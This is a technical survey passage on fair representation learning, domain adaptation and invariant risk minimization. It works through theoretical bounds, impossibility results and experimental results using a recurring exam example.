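Zemel and colleagues hoped that their representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", whatever the classifier was for. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company might use such a representation. The leadership acts as the data regulator and chooses the fairness criterion. One trusted team, the data producer, trains the encoder and releases Z. Other teams, the data consumers, train their own predictors on Z for purposes the producer may not know. The regulator can then check Z instead of every model in the company. This works only if Z stays fair and useful for outcomes the encoder was not trained on.

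### An adversary for each fairness criterion

Madras and colleagues train an encoder, a predictor, a decoder and an adversary together on the loss

α·L_Y + β·(reconstruction error) + γ·L_adv

The design is Edwards and Storkey's, but the adversary maximises a score, L_adv, that depends on the fairness criterion:

- For demographic parity, it is the attacker's score defined earlier: the shares of A and B identified correctly, added together, minus 1.
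- For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and L_adv is the sum of this score over the two outcomes.
- For equal opportunity, L_adv counts only one of the outcomes.

The best adversary's score then limits the corresponding gap for every predictor built on Z. For equalized odds, the proof applies the earlier parity argument separately within each outcome.

Madras and colleagues prefer this loss to log loss because groups can differ in size. In their example, 95% of people belong to one group, and Z is 1 for 3% of that group and 40% of the other. The total variation distance is 0.37, but an adversary trained on log loss would always guess the larger group, which scores zero on their loss. This objection applies more to the adversary's guesses than to its log loss. The log loss still reflects a leak of 0.046 bits, though it gives little weight to a leak about a small group.

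On the Adult dataset, the loss designed for a fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the gap for that criterion was small. Results were less consistent at larger gaps, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable adversarial training.

### A test on ten new tasks

Madras and colleagues then tested the encoder on tasks it had not been trained for, using insurance and medical records of over 60,000 patients from the Health dataset. The original outcome was whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death from existing illnesses, was above zero. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient was over 70. The ten new tasks were to predict whether a patient had filed a claim in each of the ten most common groups of medical conditions.

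They trained the encoder with the equalized-odds adversary and a decoder. Without the decoder, the adversary would have removed everything irrelevant to the original outcome. Setting α to zero, which removes the predictor from the loss, worked better in practice. They then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary classifier on Z for each new task. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the raw data and on representations from three other networks. The gaps below are averages of the ten they list. Each gap is the sum of the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates.

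| Input to the new classifier | Average equalized-odds gap | Probe's accuracy on age |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0.26 | Not reported |
| Network trained without a fairness term | 0.24 | 79% |
| Network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.23 | 78% |
| Network whose adversary saw only predictions and outcomes | 0.25 | 79% |
| Madras and colleagues' encoder | 0.16 | 76% |

Their encoder gave the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks, with slightly lower accuracy than the other methods. They report an average improvement of about 20% over raw data, but the gaps they list imply about 40%. Making one network's predictions fair did little to make new predictors trained on its representation fair, so the adversary needed access to Z itself.

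Some information about age remained, since always guessing the larger age group would have been right 74% of the time. The network whose adversary saw only predictions and outcomes also had a version with a decoder. That version's MMD between the age groups was almost as low as that of Madras and colleagues' encoder, but a probe recovered age with 79% accuracy.

The theorem doesn't explain the improvement on the new tasks, because it bounds the equalized-odds gap only for the outcome used in training, the Charlson index. Madras and colleagues did not establish which pairs of tasks allow fairness to transfer.

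### What no representation can guarantee

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that some of these hopes cannot be met. They require every predictor built on Z to be fair, including those of a malicious vendor. For demographic parity, they show that no useful representation can guarantee this in every population:

1. Take any predictor built on Z that accepts some people and rejects others.
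2. There must be people in one group whom it accepts and people in the other whom it rejects. If it accepts everyone in A, for example, the people it rejects are all in B.
3. Consider a population made up half of the first kind of person and half of the second. The predictor accepts all of one group and none of the other, so the parity gap is 1.

In the exam example, the encoder that changes 29% of group B's zeros to ones satisfies parity exactly in the original population. But if the only applicants for a job are people in A who failed the mock exam and people in B who passed it, Z is 0 for every applicant from A and 1 for every applicant from B. Parity also fails under a milder change, in which A's applicants are typical but only people who passed the mock exam apply from B. Z is then 1 for 56% of A's applicants and 100% of B's.

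The proof assumes that the encoder is deterministic, and adding noise can limit the gap between groups. If an encoder randomly flips X one time in four, Z is 1 for between 25% and 75% of any group, so the gap can't exceed 50 percentage points in any population. Exact parity in every population would still require Z to have the same distribution for everyone, which would make it useless for prediction.

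Changing the task is less of a problem for parity than changing the population. The definition of parity doesn't involve the outcome Y, so if Z has the same distribution in both groups, any predictor based on Z satisfies parity, whether it predicts loan defaults or exam results. The certificates from the previous section therefore cover every task, provided the population stays the same.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate a change of population with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. The example is misleading because parity compares the acceptance rates within each group, so group sizes don't matter. If the applicants are random samples of their groups, the expected acceptance rates are still equal. The guarantee fails when the mix of people within a group changes.

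Equalized odds depends on the label Y, so it can fail when only the task changes. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks in the same population, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks while guaranteeing that every predictor built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

In the exam example, suppose half of the people who pass in each group get a distinction, so 30% of A and 15% of B get one. If Z shows each person's grade, a vendor can predict both passing and distinction perfectly. But a malicious vendor could award a prize meant for people with distinctions to everyone who passes. Among people without a distinction, 43% of A and 18% of B would then get the prize.

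In the proof, a perfect predictor for one task also serves as a predictor for the other. Equalized odds then requires passing to be independent of the group given distinction, and distinction to be independent of the group given passing. If we treat one label as a prediction of the other, these conditions are equalized odds and sufficiency, which conflict when base rates differ. The 2021 version does not account for labels that are exact opposites, such as "pass" and "fail", which satisfy both conditions. *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) excludes this case.

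The result is narrower than the 2021 paper's claim that searching for such representations is "basically a futile effort". A vendor who wants only accuracy would predict distinctions perfectly and satisfy equalized odds. The theorem also requires perfect accuracy on both tasks, and Lechner and Ben-David leave limits for imperfect predictors to future work. *Fair Representation* (2021) is more positive, arguing that one representation can guarantee seven group-fairness criteria, with exact guarantees when the criteria don't conflict and approximate ones when they do.

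Lechner and Ben-David say their results seem to contradict earlier papers because those papers rely on the assumption, often unstated, that the encoder's designer knows the population in which fairness will matter. They ask researchers to state which tasks and populations a guarantee covers.

### When one outcome stands in for all the others

A representation can keep its parity guarantee on a new task and still be useless for it. Many methods determine what information Z keeps by training on one known outcome, which Pouget and colleagues call the proxy task because it stands in for the consumers' unknown tasks. Researchers usually test these methods on the same outcome.

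Pouget and colleagues point out that this test can't distinguish a rich representation from a single bit. A producer could replace Z with its prediction Ŷ for the proxy task without changing the measured accuracy or parity gap. The single bit would be easier to check, since only four yes-or-no predictors can be built on it, but it would be almost useless to a consumer with an unrelated task.

Their benchmark, TransFair, adds four transfer tasks to each of two datasets: census records of 183,896 Californians and 218,415 health records. The sensitive attribute is sex in the census data and being over 60 in the health data. They chose tasks for which a classifier trained on raw data was neither nearly perfect nor nearly useless and had a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5. They also wanted at least one task in each dataset to be almost unrelated to the proxy, as measured by how often the two labels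 agree. The table shows each proxy and its most and least related transfer tasks. METAB3 and MSC2a3 are codes for groups of medical conditions.

| Task | Agreement with proxy | Accuracy from raw data | Parity gap from raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: income above $50,000 (proxy) | 100% | 80.0% | 0.065 |
| Census: earnings | 86.3% | 84.2% | 0.066 |
| Census: weeks worked | 54.5% | 82.1% | 0.054 |
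| Health: Charlson index above zero (proxy) | 100% | 75.1% | 0.358 |
| Health: METAB3 claim | 70.3% | 78.4% | 0.394 |
| Health: MSC2a3 claim | 50.0% | 78.4% | 0.201 |

Pouget and colleagues treat two labels as independent if they agree 50% of the time, but this is exactly right only when at least one label is evenly split. If the Charlson index and MSC2a3 were independent, they would agree about 54% of the time if both had the same majority answer, or about 46% if they didn't. The two labels are therefore only roughly unrelated.

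They tested five methods: FARE, Fair Normalizing Flows, Moyer and colleagues' method, Gupta and colleagues' method, and sIPM-LFR, a newer method related to adversarial training. They trained each encoder with the proxy label as the only measure of usefulness. For each task, they then trained a small neural network on each representation five times and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap.

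All five methods did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the proxy and much worse on weakly related ones. FARE seemed best on the proxy tasks, but sIPM-LFR was as good or slightly better on several others. FARE achieved a reasonable trade-off on every task when trained directly on that task's label, so the weakly related tasks weren't inherently too hard.

On the health data, some predictors of weakly related outcomes had larger parity gaps than classifiers trained on the raw data. Judging from the table, this may be because the Charlson index is more closely tied to age than MSC2a3 claims are. An encoder trained on the index may discard the features that predict those claims without revealing age, leaving a consumer to rely on features that vary more with age. This is consistent with the theory. The total variation distance limits the gap, but an encoder that leaves a distance of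 0.3, for example, still allows a larger gap than the 0.201 from raw data.

### Training without a proxy label

An encoder can avoid depending on one outcome if it is trained to reconstruct X, as Madras and colleagues' encoder was in the transfer test. Pouget and colleagues tried this with FARE, sIPM-LFR and Moyer and colleagues' method. Their new version of FARE splits the tree so that similar people fall in the same cell, and its loss is the average squared distance between each person's features and their cell's mean.

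This substantially improved FARE on weakly related tasks but made it worse on closely related ones. The other two methods improved slightly on some tasks, such as weeks worked, but still did poorly on MSC2a3 claims. Training for reconstruction favors keeping whatever varies most in X, which may not be what a consumer needs. Pouget and colleagues suggest that combining the two losses could work better in many settings.

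Adding reconstruction can also leave FARE without its guarantee. The ordinary version used at most 200 cells, while the version with reconstruction used up to 12,800. Above 200, a certificate generally can't be computed. The benchmark covers only two datasets, measures only demographic parity, and uses only small networks as consumers.

### Encoders that adapt to each table

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on many tables. Given a new table, it takes some labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of the rest in one pass, without changing its weights. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to produce fair representations without training an encoder for each dataset.

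Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows and 6 features. For each table, training proceeds as follows:

1. The program picks a feature at random, removes it from the inputs and treats it as S. If the feature is continuous, the program divides it into groups.
2. The model receives the features, outcomes and values of S for the context rows, but only the features for the remaining rows.
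3. One part of the network predicts Y for the remaining rows, and an adversary predicts S from the same representation. A gradient reversal layer trains the representation to defeat the adversary, with a weight λ.

Because S changes from table to table, the model has to learn to hide whichever attribute the context marks as sensitive. A bank could mark sex as sensitive in its past records and get representations of new applicants without telling the model their sex.

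Kenfack and colleagues tested this on income data from Alabama, hiding sex, race and age in turn. A boosted-tree probe predicted the sensitive attribute with an average AUROC of 0.783 from the raw features, 0.746 from a similar foundation model without the fairness training, and 0.542 from FairTFM with λ = 25. They also report that the AUROC for income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805 with λ = 0.7, but the different λ means the two results come from different representations.

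They compared FairTFM with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes and with Correlation Remover, which removes linear dependence on S from the features. They fitted both older methods to the Alabama data. With boosted trees as the final classifier and sex as S, FairTFM gave better trade-offs than the prototypes, while Correlation Remover made predictions much less fair. Correlation Remover worked best with logistic regression, which is also linear.

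They also compared the models' own predictions on 120 tasks from US census data, which combined five outcomes, three sensitive attributes and eight states. The equalized-odds gap here is the larger of the differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness training | 77.0% | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
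| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 74.4% | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairPFN, trained for causal fairness | 69.0% | 0.695 | 0.043 | 0.078 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

FairTFM lowered both gaps but also reduced accuracy. Its smaller network may explain part of the accuracy loss relative to TabPFNv2.5. In a controlled comparison on ten tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had smaller gaps than an otherwise identical model without fairness training and finished with about the same accuracy. Kenfack and colleagues say that FairTFM can be both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, but that claim relies on choosing among versions saved during training. In the table, which uses the final versions, FairPFN has the smallest parity gap. Conventional models retrained with fairness constraints also did better than FairTFM on equalized odds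 when age was the sensitive attribute.

FairTFM can partly get around Lechner and colleagues' result for changing populations, because its context can contain people from the new population. But it has no certificate, and it needs those people's sensitive attributes and outcomes. In the Alabama experiment, the final classifiers predicted income, which was also the outcome in the context, so the experiment tested whether one pretrained model can adapt to a new table, but not whether a representation released once stays fair and useful for a purpose its producer didn't know.

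## Domain-invariant representations

A hospital that wants to use an X-ray classifier may have thousands of images but no labels for them. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a predictor for such a target domain, using unlabelled target data and labelled data from a source domain, such as another hospital. The usual method, which Ganin and colleagues used in their experiments, is to train for low error on the source while making the distribution of the representation Z similar in both domains.

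Formally, this is the same task of hiding S, with the domain as S, and the 2022 analysis of trade-offs by Zhao and colleagues covers both it and fairness. But the aims differ. The domain isn't sensitive, so it does no harm if a probe can tell which hospital an image came from, as long as predictions on the target are accurate. Errors on the source matter only as a guide to errors on the target, whereas in fairness, errors on both groups matter. The target also has no labels, so the developer can't measure the error on it.

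### The bound that seemed to justify alignment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on the target error of any predictor h from a chosen class H. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d + λ

- ε_S(h) is the predictor's error on the source, which labelled source data can estimate.
- ½·d is the divergence between the domains: the largest difference in how often any two predictors in H disagree. Estimating it takes no labels.
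- λ is the lowest total of source and target error that any single predictor in H can reach. Estimating it takes target labels.

The proof compares h with the predictor h* that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. That rate is at most ½·d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
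3. Whenever they disagree on a source case, one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
4. Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

In the exam example, let group A be last year's candidates, whose results are known, and group B this year's, who have taken only the mock exam. For the predictor Ŷ = X, the source error is 20%, the divergence is 18% and λ is 40%. These add up to a bound of 78% on the target error, which is actually 20%.

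Although loose, the bound seemed to explain why alignment should work. A classifier trained to distinguish source from target data can estimate the divergence, and training an encoder to defeat that classifier reduces the divergence. Training on source labels reduces the first term. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by the same group (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues), assumes that the remaining term, λ, is small for any reasonable representation.

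The earlier paper illustrates the bound with a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The program learned from 100 labelled sentences of financial news and then labelled biomedical abstracts. The distance in the table comes from a linear domain classifier and is at most 2.

| Representation | Training loss on source | Distance between domains | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million features | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
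| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes each feature by how often it occurs together with features common in both domains. It was the only representation with low values for both measurable terms, and it had the lowest target error. But the comparison covered only three representations on one task, and none of them came from training an encoder to minimise the distance.

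### Perfect alignment with the wrong classes

The bound holds for a fixed representation, but λ changes with the encoder. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that encoding the data can never raise the divergence or lower λ. Training can therefore reduce both measurable terms while λ, which is not measured, grows.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an example where this makes the predictor fail completely. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 for inputs between −½ and 1½ and 0 for the rest, so a single rule classifies both domains perfectly and λ is zero.

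Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Z is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so the alignment is perfect. But the positives are in the upper half of this range in the source and in the lower half in the target. Any prediction for a given z is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a predictor's two error rates always add up to 100%, and one with no errors on the source is wrong about every target case.

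A better encoder also adds 1 to source inputs but replaces each target input x with 2 − x. It too aligns the domains perfectly, and it puts the positives in the upper half of both. The two encoders have the same source error and the same divergence, so the training data gives no basis for choosing the better one.

A similar mistake is possible in the exam example. The earlier encoder, which releases X for group A and 1 − X for group B, brings the representations of the two years closer together and leaves the source error at 20%, but it raises the target error from 20% to 80%.

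This can happen even when the encoder treats both domains the same way. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, each input has two coordinates, and the label depends on the sign of the second. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Either coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly, but if the encoder keeps only the first, a classifier trained on the source gets every target label wrong.

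### When class proportions differ

In these examples an aligned encoder could still have been a good one. When the domains contain the classes in different proportions, alignment itself forces errors. Zhao and colleagues prove that

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½·(d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z))²

whenever d_JS(Y) is at least d_JS(Z). Here d_JS(Y) is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions of the two domains, and d_JS(Z) is the same distance for the representation. (It is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.) The proof follows the same path as the fairness bound. Using a separate encoder for each domain doesn't avoid the limit.

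In the exam example, the Jensen–Shannon lower bound on the sum of the errors is only 3.3 points under perfect alignment. The fairness bound of Zhao and Gordon, which also applies to two domains, gives 30 points. The Jensen–Shannon bound can even be zero when the errors are large. This happens in the example with the shifted intervals, where the errors add up to 100% but the bound is zero because half of each domain is positive.

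Both bounds apply to the sum of the source and target errors, but a user cares only about the target error. All the errors could fall on the source, but training keeps the source error low, which pushes errors onto the target. The earlier encoder that aligns the groups by changing 29% of B's zeros to ones leaves the source error at 20% but raises the target error from 20% to 35%. The sum of the first two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound falls from 38 points to 20, even though the target error rises.

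Zhao and colleagues tested domain-adversarial training on three datasets of handwritten and street-number digits with different class proportions. In four transfers between these datasets, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline was larger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source. The paper reports these results only as plots, and some of the decline could be ordinary overfitting to the source.

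Johansson and colleagues isolated the cause better by using the same digit dataset, MNIST, as source and target, and removing one digit class after another from the target only. The source still covered everything in the target, so ordinary training should have worked well, but the adversarial method's error rose steadily as the class proportions diverged. When they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on target labels, the new predictor did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The encoder had kept the information about the digits, but a predictor trained on the source couldn't use it properly on the target.

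### Aligning within classes

One response is to match the domains separately within each class, which is class-conditional invariance with the domain as S. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition generalized label shift. In ordinary label shift, class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Generalized label shift requires only the distribution of Z within each class to stay the same, so photographs and drawings of a chair can look different as long as their representations match.

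Under this condition, a predictor's source and target errors add up to at most twice its error rate on the source class it predicts worst. Low overall error on the source doesn't guarantee low error on the target. Suppose 90% of last year's candidates had passed. Then 69% of those who failed the mock exam would still have passed the final one, so the most accurate predictor for the source predicts that everyone passes. It would be wrong about 70% of this year's candidates, although X satisfies the condition exactly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore give every class equal weight in the prediction loss, which in this example restores the rule Ŷ = X. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) also warns that matching the conditional distributions may not be enough.

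The target cases have no class labels, so a method called CDAN uses predictions instead. It gives the adversary Z multiplied by the predictor's class probabilities. This assumes that the predictions are mostly right on the target domain before adaptation has succeeded. The lower bound also still applies, because fully matching the combined features would make each predicted class as common in one domain as in the other.

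### Reweighting the source

Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid that by giving each source example of class y the weight w_y = P_T(Y = y)/P_S(Y = y) and aligning the target with the reweighted source. The weights can be estimated without target labels. Let C be a table of how often each combination of prediction and true class occurs in the source, and let μ list how often each prediction occurs in the target. Under generalized label shift, μ = C·w, which can be solved for w if C is invertible.

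For Ŷ = X in the exam example, the equations are

0.48·w₁ + 0.08·w₀ = 0.38
0.12·w₁ + 0.32·w₀ = 0.62

The solution is w₁ = 0.5 and w₀ = 1.75. Since 60% of last year's candidates passed, the method correctly estimates that 30% of this year's will. In the reweighted source, X is 1 for 38% of people, as in the target, so the encoder doesn't need to change anything.

The answer depends on people with the same outcome doing equally well in the mock exam each year. Suppose instead that this year's pass rate is still 60% but the mock was harder, so X is 1 for 55% of those who will pass and 12.5% of those who will fail. X is again 1 for 38% of the target, so the method again infers a pass rate of 30%, and the unlabelled data can't reveal the mistake.

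Correct weights don't guarantee correct matching either. In the example with the shifted intervals, both weights are 1 and the alignment is perfect, but the classes are swapped. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that reweighted alignment is sufficient if the representation space can be divided into one region per class, with each class staying in its own region in both domains.

Their algorithm re-estimates the weights after every pass through the data, using a quadratic program that keeps them nonnegative. They built 100 digit tasks with different class proportions, and the reweighted version of domain-adversarial training beat the original on all of them. Reweighting also improved CDAN on 94 of them. The gains grew with the difference in proportions. On four standard benchmarks, reweighting raised the accuracy of domain-adversarial training by 1.2 to 2.7 points. When the researchers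 kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes, the gains were 5.6 to 9.3 points.

They also tried the true weights in each part of the loss separately. The results for the unbalanced digit tasks show that nearly all the benefit came from changing what the adversary compares:

| Where the true weights enter | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83.2% |
| Prediction loss only | 84.5% |
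| Adversary's loss only | 94.4% |
| Both | 94.5% |

Their main results use the best test accuracy each method reached during training. Picking that point requires target labels, which a real user wouldn't have. This especially favours the original method, because its accuracy declines as training continues.

*Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) combines the two responses by alternating between estimating the target domain's class proportions and aligning the domains within each class.

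### Matching supports instead of distributions

Johansson and colleagues argue that adaptation does not require equal distributions. A predictor can learn about every kind of target case from the source if each kind occurs there often enough, even if some kinds are more common in one domain than the other. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. In the exam example, both mock results occur in both years, so the supports already match and X can stay as it is.

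Their bound on the target error has three terms: a reweighted source error, a penalty for target cases in regions the source barely covers, and a term for information the encoder loses. The last term can't be measured without target labels, but it is zero if the encoder is invertible. The theory assumes covariate shift, which means a given input has the same chance of each label in both domains.

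Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, also replace exact matching with a weaker requirement. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, show that the one-dimensional output of certain domain classifiers preserves differences in support. Their method therefore aligns the supports of these outputs instead of working with the whole of Z. They report that it is more robust to changes in class proportions than other alignment methods.

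Support matching still assumes that the encoder places target cases among source cases of the same class. The shifted intervals have identical supports, so a support penalty would not penalize that encoder either. *CASUAL* (2023) tries to prevent such mismatches by aligning supports within each class, which again requires estimating the target labels.

### Alignment and large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small networks or older image models. An encoder pretrained on a very large and varied collection may already represent drawn and photographed chairs similarly, leaving less of a difference for alignment to remove. *PAS* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which the best pretraining, without any target data, beat the best adaptation methods. With a modern pretrained network, older adaptation methods did better than newer ones, no method won on every benchmark, and adaptation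 sometimes lowered accuracy.

More recent results are only indirect evidence on this question. In a comparison over twelve image transfers in *Unified modality separation* (2025), CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, averaged 71.8% without adaptation. Six adaptation methods, apparently with labels for 5% of the target images, averaged between 72.8% and 78.0%. These figures can't separate the effect of alignment from that of the labels. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) aligns the domains by pulling a smaller network's features for both towards those of DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, instead of matching the domains directly.

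Better pretraining may reduce the need for exact alignment, but it can't make exact alignment safer when class proportions differ between domains, because the lower bounds on error hold for any representation, however the encoder was trained.

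## Invariant prediction across environments

Domain adaptation needs at least unlabelled data from the target, but the developer of an X-ray classifier may have no data from the hospitals that will later buy it. In domain generalization, the developer trains on labelled data from several environments and wants accurate predictions in a new one. Many domain generalization methods aim for invariant prediction instead of alignment. They allow Z to have a different distribution in each environment, as long as it predicts Y in the same way.

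In the exam example, with the groups as environments, the mock exam result X isn't enough for invariant prediction, because the same result means better prospects in A than in B. Recoding X or adding noise doesn't help, because the odds of passing remain 3.5 times as high in A for every value of Z. Suppose the data also record who took a preparatory course. In A, 75% of people took it, and in B, 25% did. In both groups, 75% of those who took it pass, compared with 15% of the others, which reproduces the base rates of 60% and 30%. If Z records only whether someone took the course, it satisfies invariant prediction exactly, although it predicts the group with 75% accuracy. An encoder trained to align the distributions of the groups would have to discard or distort this information.

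### Looking for causes

The idea comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observe that predictions based on the causes of Y generally keep working when conditions change, while other predictions may fail badly. They therefore search for causes by looking for predictions that keep working. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the input variables and keeps those whose relation to Y appears to be the same in every environment. With high probability the true set of causes is among the subsets it keeps, so a variable that appears in all of them is probably a cause. This assumes that the environments don't directly change how Y arises from its causes.

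In the exam example, the course alone meets the condition. The course and the mock exam together also meet it if people with the same final outcome do equally well in the mock, whatever their group and whether or not they took the course. The course is the only variable in both subsets. If one group sits a harder mock, the two together no longer meet the condition, but the course alone still does.

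The number of subsets doubles with every variable and passes a million at 20. The method also needs input variables that could plausibly be causes, which the pixels of a photograph are not. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore replace the choice of variables with a learned encoder. They illustrate the aim with three equations:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
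Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Fitting a linear regression in each gives these coefficients:

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ is the same in both environments. Ordinary training on the pooled data puts most of the weight on X₂, which predicts Y better in both. The resulting model's predictions would be absurd in a new environment where X₂ was fixed at a million. Distribution alignment fails here because the variance of X₁ itself changes. Invariant causal prediction also has trouble, because it checks whether prediction errors have the same distribution everywhere, and the noise in Y varies.

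### The two-level problem and its penalty

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) looks for an encoder Φ on which one predictor w is the best possible in every training environment at once:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)
subject to: w minimises R_e(w′∘Φ) over all predictors w′, for every environment e

R_e is the average loss in environment e. For squared error and log loss, the best predictor outputs the average of Y for each value of Z, so the constraint requires that average to be the same in all environments. With a binary outcome, this requirement is equivalent to invariant prediction.

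The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ requires a separate minimisation in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a simpler penalty, based on the distances between the best linear predictors for each environment, is discontinuous at the solution they want. As the encoder shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best predictor's weight on it grows to offset the shrinking, until X₂ vanishes completely.

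Their practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, multiplies it by a fixed number w = 1, and asks whether changing w would reduce the loss:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·(the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero and the penalty is positive. In the exam example, pooled training on X predicts a pass with probability 77% if X = 1 and 17% if X = 0. With the loss ½(prediction − Y)², the derivative is −0.047 in A, where larger predictions would reduce the loss, and +0.047 in B, where smaller ones would. Using the course instead of X to predict 75% or 15% gives a derivative of zero in both groups.

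### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flip it at random for a quarter of the images, so shape predicts it with at most 75% accuracy. The colour agrees with the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does during training, but a model that uses only colour will be right just 10% of the time in the test environment.

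| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained without colour, using only the difference between an environment where colour matched the label 80% of the time and one where it matched 90% of the time. Matching the overall distribution of Z across environments would not have been enough. About half the images are red in every environment, so an encoder that kept only colour would be perfectly aligned. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional alignment could have worked as well as IRM here, since the digits and base rates are the same in every environment, but it would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

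### Too few environments

Two environments were enough to rule out colour, but the proof that IRM finds relations that hold everywhere covers only linear models and requires many more environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many are needed. In its model, each example has invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. Both are normally distributed, with means that depend on the label. The encoder receives a mixture of both kinds of feature and has unlimited data from each training environment.

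If the mixture is linear and there are more than d training environments, then apart from degenerate cases every useful solution that meets IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. With d or fewer, and averages that are linearly independent, IRM's best solution uses them. A small example shows why. Suppose there are two environmental features, each with variance 1, and two training environments:

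| | Averages for positives | Averages for negatives | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 and 1 | −2 and −1 | 3 or −3 |
| Environment 2 | 1 and 2 | −1 and −2 | 3 or −3 |

Each feature relates to the label differently in the two environments, but their sum relates to it in the same way. An encoder can therefore add the sum to the invariant features, still meet the constraint, and achieve a lower loss than with the invariant features alone. In a new environment where positive examples average −2 and −1 on the two features, the sum tends to indicate the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 3 would have prevented this, because no combination of the features has the same relationship to the label in all three. Photographs can easily have hundreds of environmental features, while most datasets have only a handful of environments.

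When the mixture isn't linear, even more than d environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that behaves well only on familiar data:

1. Draw a ball around each training environment's average environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples.
2. Inside the balls, output only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, output everything, and let the predictor use it as ERM would.

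The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with d. For one choice of radius it is at most e^(−d/8), or about 4 in a million when d is 100, and IRMv1's penalty shrinks with the square of that bound. The encoder therefore looks almost perfectly invariant in training. In an environment far from all the others, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the model predicts as ERM does. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label is also strongly reversed there, the model can be wrong more than 90% of the time.

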